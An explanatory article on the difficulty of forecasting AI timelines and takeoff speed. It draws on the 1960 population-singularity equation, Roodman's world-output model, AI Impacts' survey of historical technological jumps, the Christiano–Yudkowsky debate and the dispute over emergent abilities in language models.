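# Why AI timelines and takeoff are hard to predict: sudden jumps, structural change and forecasting error

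## What a timeline or takeoff forecast claims, and how it can fail

A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over the dates when artificial intelligence (AI) might reach a defined level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although forecasters draw the line in different places. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to go from substantially helping AI research to far exceeding human ability, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. None of these methods has a track record on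 AGI itself.

The date matters because preparation takes time. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Someone certain that such AI was two years away would not start writing it.

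Takeoff speed matters because people and institutions do not speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A fast takeoff could also remove the warnings that usually prompt regulation. Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) draws a comparison with cars and guns, which people first met in weak versions, learning from harms they could manage. Five years of AI progress in one year might skip that stage, and might turn one company's one-year lead into a lead of many years.

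### Reading a distribution

The evidence does not single out one year, and different years call for different plans, so a forecaster has to spread probability across a range of years. Here is an invented example of the distribution one might have made at the end of 2026 for the arrival of some milestone.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
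| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, 2028. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, which falls in 2030. Other percentiles work the same way: arrival is 10% likely by the end of 2027, the 10th percentile, and 90% likely by the end of 2045, the 90th. The period between those two dates is the 80% interval, and the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the milestone falls outside it.

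The mode comes before the median here because the distribution is skewed to the right. Arrival can't be in the past, but it could be delayed indefinitely. Probability is highest soon after the present and declines over the following decades. Only 30% of it has accumulated by the end of the modal year, so the median must be later.

Real forecasts can spread their probability over decades. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that it peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. A planner who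 used only the median would prepare for arrival during the next term and neglect the other possibilities.

Comparing different summary statistics can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with the date its new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. One of them, the Washington Post, had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Anyone who compared the mode with the median in the table above would report a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The date from median parameters can also differ considerably from the median forecast. Because the parameters interact, the median outcome of thousands of runs with randomly drawn values need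 not match the outcome of one run with median values.

### Growth, and what is growing

Most timeline models extend some growing quantity until it crosses a threshold. The doubling time stays constant in exponential growth and keeps getting shorter in superexponential growth. If a quantity first doubles in 12 months, ten doublings take 120 months with exponential growth, but about 78 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

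The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data, since the first three doublings take 36 months on one and about 32.5 on the other. The second curve's shrinking doubling times add up to 120 months, at which point its equation gives infinity. This finite-time singularity shows only that the equation must fail before then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list the choice of curve among the big weaknesses of their earlier method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. People disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete will be, and their predictions can differ vastly as a result.

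The quantity on the horizontal axis is often not time but effective compute. "Compute" is the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Effective compute adjusts it for better algorithms: it is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of a reference year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of raw training compute at about 4.5 times a year, while the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. Counting from a reference year set at 1:

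- After one year: 4.5 (raw compute) × 3 (algorithms) = 13.5
- After two years: 20.25 (raw compute) × 9 (algorithms) ≈ 182

Researchers can express algorithmic progress as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. A harder problem is that the multiplier used to calculate effective compute may not be a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the transformer that underlies current systems and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. An algorithm's advantage can therefore grow with the size of the training run, and the measured rate of progress depends on which old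 algorithm serves as the baseline. Effective compute is still a useful common measure, but a forecast that uses a fixed multiplier assumes that these differences don't matter.

### How a definition moves the date

Two forecasters with identical beliefs about technology can give different years because they have different events in mind. In 2024, Convergence Analysis examined an example from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. One question asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when, for any occupation, machines could be built that would do the work better and more cheaply. The median answers were more than 60 years apart in all three survey years. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, but the second question was labelled "full automation of labour", and Convergence Analysis suspects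 that some respondents pictured machines at work throughout the economy.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

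Forecasters also define takeoff speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would take minutes to days, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it in economic output, and called a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even this slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by ordinary standards. The two measures can also diverge, since AI capability could advance rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy outside barely grows.

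A forecast that others can check therefore needs a defined milestone, a date, a probability and any conditions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its November forecast is that AI will "likely" reach the point during 2027 at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. "Likely" is vague, but the update gives a 35–65% probability of reaching a more demanding milestone before 2028. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a missed date would not count against it if governments or companies imposed one.

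### Three ways to miss

Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 1, and a forecaster expects it to double every year, reaching 8 after three years, but it reaches 64 instead. At least three different histories could have produced that result.

The measure may have doubled every year as expected, except that one invention multiplied it by eight overnight. This is a discontinuity, a jump that is large compared with what the earlier trend predicted. Or the doubling time may have fallen from twelve months to six just after the forecast because something altered the process that generates progress, which is structural change. Or the doubling time may have been six months all along, and poor early measurements made it look like twelve, which is ordinary error. The forecast misses by the same amount in all three cases, but later growth differs. After the jump, the old trend resumes and the measure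 reaches 128 at the end of the fourth year. In the other two cases, it keeps doubling every six months and reaches 256, so only better measurements of the past can distinguish structural change from ordinary error.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the measure used and on how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, must happen at once to qualify. Sarma and colleagues cite research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. When researchers replaced an all-or-nothing score with a finer one, the results showed smooth improvement instead.

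Structural change can happen without a surprise invention. Ord points out in Wiblin's interview that training compute grew quickly partly because companies spent more and redirected existing chip capacity to AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, so the trend could slow without any technical failure. AI could also speed it up. If AI systems take over most AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and growth rates estimated from the years of human research no longer apply. The main views of takeoff differ on how strong this feedback is. Some people expect AI to accelerate research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each step. Others expect years of progress to fit into months once most of the research is automated. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to limit the pace however much AI contributes.

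Responses to AI, such as regulation, public opposition or a collapse in investment, can also change how it develops, and so can forecasts. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts on chips double at regular intervals, became a planning target for the semiconductor industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A frightening AI forecast could instead make the predicted event less likely by provoking a slowdown.

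Ordinary error can be just as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the figure of 4.5 times a year for growth in raw compute has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022–2024. Compute would take under three years to grow a thousandfold at the top of that range and 17 years at the bottom. A model can also leave out a cause. Earlier work treated algorithmic progress as a function of time, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of it may have come from the growth of compute, because the most valuable innovations bring larger gains in bigger training runs. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a model that extends the two trends separately would leave out this effect.

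More data help most with ordinary error. If measurement errors are independent, four times as many observations roughly halve the uncertainty in an estimated growth rate, and a missing cause tends to produce a pattern in the forecast errors. But compute grew and algorithms improved together for a decade, so a longer record of the same kind would not have separated their effects, and Gundlach and colleagues had to run experiments to do so.

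If a structural change occurs, extra observations from before it can make a forecast worse, because they narrow the error bars around a relation that no longer holds. A long smooth record makes frequent jumps less plausible, but it doesn't show when the next one will happen. A forecaster who takes structural change or a jump seriously has to assign it a probability in advance, by judgement or by analogy with other technologies, which widens the forecast distribution.

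### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained on only half the occasions when the forecaster had given it 80% or more. Someone who quotes the long-run average every day can be calibrated but useless, so the Brier score also depends on how well forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. In the modern form described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.095 on this scale,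 against 0.21 for answering 30% every time. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because the original formula counts rain and no rain separately.) Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, since someone who believes the probability is 80% expects 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

Scoring a forecaster's accuracy requires many resolved questions, and AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over to AGI forecasts. Past forecasts and measurements can partly substitute for scores when their assumptions are open to inspection. The nine cases here range from a 1960 population equation to forecasts revised in November 2026, and include trend lines, simulations, surveys and a measurement inside an AI company. In most of them, later events or better data have already tested some of the assumptions.

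## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

The oldest of the nine forecasts concerned the number of people on Earth, and its date has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and fitted a curve to them. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and *Science* published the result. The date was also Heinz von Foerster's birthday, and UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni profile of his laboratory, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. But the curve did fit the data:

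N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the year. The paper fitted the three constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The remaining gaps were typically about 7%. The singularity's date had an error range of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was part of the joke. That range covered only the uncertainty in fitting this curve, not the chance that population would stop following it. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

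### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose that the percentage growth rate of a quantity y is not fixed, as in exponential growth, but proportional to y itself, so that twice as many people grow twice as fast:

dy/dt = a·y²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/y instead of y. Dividing both sides by y² shows that 1/y falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, t*, and when 1/y is zero, y is infinite. So:

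1/y = a(t* − t), and therefore y = 1/(a(t* − t))

This curve is a hyperbola. Its growth rate, a·y, equals 1/(t* − t), which is 1% per year a century before the singularity and 10% per year a decade before it. Each doubling takes half the time that remains. The exponent in the 1960 equation is 0.99 instead of 1, which makes almost no difference. Counting from 1960, the doublings take about 33 years, then 17, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many fit before the end of 2026. Some AI forecasts also use shrinking doubling times, though not always this formula.

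Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population gets larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and form coalitions. In their view, a large enough coalition can act like a single player in a game against nature, so a bigger population might live better and grow faster. Economists later explained the faster growth by ideas. More people make more discoveries, everyone can use a discovery without using it up, and the extra output supports more people.

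### What population did instead

The table compares the equation's output with the population series that the economist David Roodman compiled for the 2020 paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. His series ends in 2019 at 7.62 billion, and the last row adds one more year of growth at the same pace.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation ÷ actual |
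|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 0.92 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 0.89 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 1.13 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. UA.News's *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who notes that the equation was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Its prediction overtook the actual population between 1993 and 1994. For the middle of 2026 the equation gives about 480 billion people. The United Nations estimate is about 8.3 billion, as dpa-AFX reports in *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

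The growth rate diverged from the equation much earlier than the total did. In Roodman's series, annual growth dropped below the rate the equation required in 1974 and never caught up. Population was still above the curve then because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s, and that lead took almost twenty years to disappear. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding long after the process behind it had changed.

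The link between output and population had changed. For most of history, as Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people, and living standards barely changed. Then, in most of the world, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a shift known as the demographic transition. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, and dpa-AFX puts the current figure at about 2.2. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

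This is structural change, because the relation between population size and growth reversed. A critic could instead call it an omitted cause, since an equation that included income and education might have allowed for the reversal. The demographer Ronald Lee built a model in which technology eventually slows population growth, but he did so in 1988, when the slowdown was well under way.

The close fit to the past could not have shown that growth would slow, because nearly all of those two thousand years came before the demographic transition. There was some evidence in western Europe, where birth rates had been falling for generations by 1960. But von Foerster and colleagues used world totals, partly to smooth out local fluctuations, and this also hid the countries that had changed first.

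The 1960 forecast was conditional. The line under the paper's title says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. The paper ends by proposing a control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", to halve the birth rate, which meant families of just over two children. No global peoplo-stat was built, but IBTimes UK reports in *Another Doomsday?* (2026) that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

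### Roodman's version for world output

Interest in the curve outlasted the slowdown in population growth because economic output kept growing quickly after births declined. Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars.

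History also contains shocks such as the Black Death, so Roodman added randomness:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The term with s represents output people reinvest in future growth. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows at a faster percentage rate. The term with δ is a steady gain or loss, such as depreciation. The final term adds random shocks, dW, whose strength depends on σ and the size of the economy. Without the last two terms, and with B equal to 1, the equation gives the hyperbola above.

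Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without depreciation and shocks, each doubling of output would therefore raise the growth rate by about 46%. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

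He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable. It didn't. Starting from the 2019 economy, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. As in 1960, these figures allow for error in the fitted constants but not for a wrong equation. The dates also move a good deal with the data:

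| Data fitted | Median explosion date |
|---|---|
| Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman's preferred version) | 2047 |
| Output, 1 million BCE to 2019 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| The same period, with Bradford De Long's output estimates | 2022 |
| Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

The row that stops in 2000 counts most against the model. A fit to data through 2000 put the explosion 31 years away. A fit through 2019 still put it 28 years away, because the economy had not accelerated as the model required. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but output grew 2.9% that year in Roodman's data.

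Roodman reports this weakness himself. He fitted the model only to earlier data and tested it on each later point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and output since 1990 was low relative to them. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been steadier. The model did far worse when fitted to income per person instead of total output, with a median predicted date for the explosion before 6600 BCE.

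He does not expect infinite output either. The time inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out, and people also change their behaviour when circumstances change. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might spike, collapse or do both.

### AI and the missing link

This instability is worth taking seriously even though the population forecast failed. Roodman illustrates why with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, each of the other inputs yields twice as much and output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so all four inputs grow from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

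The chain works only if more output leads to more of every important input. The demographic transition broke it because population, and with it the number of inventors, stopped growing in proportion to output as societies got richer. Standard growth models avoid the explosion in a similar way, by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

AI could restore the link, because if machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, output can buy more machines directly, without waiting for people to be born and educated. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the same funder under its new name, finds that growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Models of takeoff apply the same feedback to AI research. The old curve might therefore describe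 the future better than it described the past sixty years, but the argument depends on what AI can replace, and the curve's fit to ancient population figures adds little support.

Even full automation might not be enough for explosive growth. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one parameter can switch these models from explosive growth to slowing growth. Suppose the output available for reinvestment is proportional to capital raised to some power, where capital includes the machines that do the work. If the power is slightly below 1, each addition to capital brings a smaller return and growth slows down. If it is above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an explosion, but also of steady growth, which in this simple model needs a power of exactly 1. To know which case applies, we would need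 to measure the returns once AI does most of the work, and a curve fitted to the human past can't tell us what they will be.

Scarce natural resources could also stop the process. Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up resources that renew slowly. Output took off, resources plunged, and output fell with them. The simulation is crude because it leaves out adaptations such as switching to cleaner energy or saving water, but it shows that accelerating growth can end in collapse. A milder limit, such as the energy supply, would leave output high but finite, and the amount of growth before reaching it would depend on how far the limit was above today's economy.

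### One curve or several phases

The ancient data are poor. The first two points in Roodman's main series are 5,000 years apart. Estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but largely because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Income per person before 1500 is mostly assumed or interpolated, so the early output series is close to population converted into dollars. Still, when Roodman scaled the figures up or down, changing the oldest ones most, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This did not test whether the points belong on one curve.

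In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with separate exponential phases for hunting, farming and industry. Each phase multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another phase might begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

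The phases fit Roodman's awkward results better than a single curve does, since they allow for an abrupt industrial revolution followed by steadier growth. But they are a weak basis for prediction, because three phases contain only two transitions. If growth follows a hyperbola, it should speed up as the singularity approaches, so the steady decades since 1990 are evidence against a singularity in 2047. If growth comes in phases, a steady rate is normal until the next phase begins, and the growth record alone is little help in predicting when that will be.

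## The search for sudden jumps in past technologies

Hanson's two transitions are too few to show how often progress jumps, but individual technologies offer many more cases. The research group AI Impacts spent about five years collecting examples to learn whether AI might also improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

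### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts measured each jump by how early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took only five, so the machine is 95 years early. The group counted every jump of more than ten years, and called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend. Even a large jump might not qualify if the data were noisy or sparse.

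Deciding what the earlier trend was also took judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else. They kept the old growth rate after one surprising record and switched to a faster one only after two in a row.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 10 years | Robust, over 100 years |
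|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten of the events produced a robust jump of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor. Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, are not on the list. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, partly because the earlier treatment already worked.

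### Bombs, superconductors and aeroplanes

Over about a thousand years, explosives slowly improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 if the earlier trend is drawn differently.

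AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the bomb's share of the Manhattan Project's cost. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the weapon.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. From 1911 to 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose from about 4 kelvin to just under 30, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out much higher temperatures. A ceramic reached 35 kelvin in 1986, and another reached 93 the next year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate as 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin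 increase between the two ceramics represented 58 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141 years of progress in one year, a jump of 140 years. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, fast enough to cover the same increase in about ten years.

The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 had a different cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aeroplanes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record for ocean crossings all at once.

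In all three cases, a new kind of technology overtook an old one whose limits it did not share. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, the ceramics were not bound by the supposed 30-kelvin limit, and aeroplanes did not have to push through water. The jumps also showed up on narrow measures, and the new technology could be worse on others. Early transatlantic aeroplanes, for example, were poorly suited to carrying large numbers of passengers.

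Jumps and structural change often came together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI progress should not assume that the old trend will resume from a higher level.

### What the count can say about AI

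On average, each trend had one robust jump of more than a century's progress per thousand years, and those jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. A naive base rate drawn from the first figure would give AI a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade.

The figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. It drew them from about ninety suggestions, gathered from friends, readers, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and it describes its rates as something like an upper bound. The choice of measure affects the figure as much. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

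Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can depend on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Against a straight or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, the type of curve used in the 1960 population forecast. Extended forward, that curve reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. The ship lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

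Early data are also thin. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, quite possibly because records of earlier machines have been lost. A few ancient trends also contribute thousands of years with hardly any observations, so pooling every year of every trend gives an average rate of about 0.02% a year instead of 0.1%.

The study included two measures of AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. This is only weak reassurance, because ten years of progress is a far bigger change for AI than for bridges. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 200 billion. A two-year jump, which AI Impacts would not have counted, would multiply it by 182 and could still upset the plans of governments and rival companies.

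### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The study grew partly out of a disagreement about whether AI would take off gradually. The best-known people on opposing sides are Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. It also predicts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

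Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Investors and engineers will therefore find and use each small improvement as it becomes possible. The bomb fits this view fairly well. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there, and buyers of explosives cared more about cost than about weight.

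Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet humans have reached the Moon while chimpanzees make only simple tools. A modest change in design can apparently produce a vast change in what a mind can do. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology. Once selection began to favour the relevant abilities, he argued, progress was quick because the easy improvements had not yet been made. AI developers, by contrast, are constantly looking for such improvements. A similar jump in AI is therefore more likely if the most important abilities appear as a by-product of something else than if developers already measure and pay for them.

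Yudkowsky also compares AI with a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite. The comparison is about a single pile going from almost inert to extremely reactive, though Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that people often confuse it with the jump in explosive power. In a pile, each fission triggers k others on average. If k is 0.9, one fission leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and if k is 0.99, the total is 100. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Builders can raise k smoothly by adding uranium, but nothing dramatic happens until a last small addition takes k past 1. In Yudkowsky's picture, AI improvements that lead to further AI improvements could cross a similar threshold.

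The pile shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that k for AI research is close to 1, or that k would stay above 1 as ideas became harder to find. Supporters of either view can also hold on to it despite awkward evidence by switching measures afterwards, so bets between Yudkowsky and Christiano need exact terms. They found one such bet in mathematics, on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, and Yudkowsky had given that outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had.

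### One improvement on three scales

Whether progress looks gradual can depend entirely on which measure is plotted. Suppose three models solve a problem in steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. A model's chance of getting ten steps right is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. Its average number of steps up to and including the first error is 1 divided by its error rate per step.

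| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps | Average steps to first error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 20 |

Progress slows in the first column, where the gain falls from ten points to five. It is steady in the second column and exponential in the third.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the word for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing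 scoring had created most of the jumps. When nearly correct answers received partial credit, the same family of models improved smoothly.

That settles less than it seems to, because a user who needs the right total gets no value from an answer with nearly all its digits correct. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be the one that matters. A smooth curve found afterwards helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which finer score to watch and what level of it is needed to complete the whole task.

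Later experiments complicated both positions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed far more steps correctly, even where small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The table holds accuracy constant, so real tasks will differ from it. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A company that trains one large model at a time could therefore see a real jump in performance,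 even though the odds of success had been improving smoothly.

### A scale without equal units

For a single task, a forecaster can at least choose the measure that matters. *General capability* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that this isn't possible for AI as a whole. Saying that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a big leap, requires a scale with equal units, such as Celsius, where each degree stands for the same amount of warming. Test scores don't have equal units. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

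Lewis compares two popular graphs. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises in a fairly straight line. The other shows the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It rises exponentially. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fits this equation to the scores:

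score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped curve σ turns the difference between C and D into a score between 0 and 1. With α equal to 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two models are three units apart. The size of a unit depends on the shape of σ, which researchers chose by convention, and another curve fits the data about equally well.

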